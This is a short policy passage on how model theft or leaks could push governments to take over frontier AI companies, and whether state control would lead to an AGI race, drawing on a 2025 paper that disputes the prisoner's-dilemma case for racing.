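Leaks could also make a government takeover of AI companies more likely. If theft destroyed the commercial value of frontier models, companies might ask the state for the money investors no longer provided. If a foreign government stole a model, officials would have another reason to step in, as in the LessWrong scenario where a government secures a company and then starts to race. These ideas are plausible, but they are guesses because no government has yet taken over a leading AI company.

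State control wouldn't have to lead to a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The paper disputes this, partly because one country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too. A government can also negotiate limits with other governments and enforce them at home, which a company can't do. But slowing down would be riskier for a government if it thought a rival could steal its best model and build on it.
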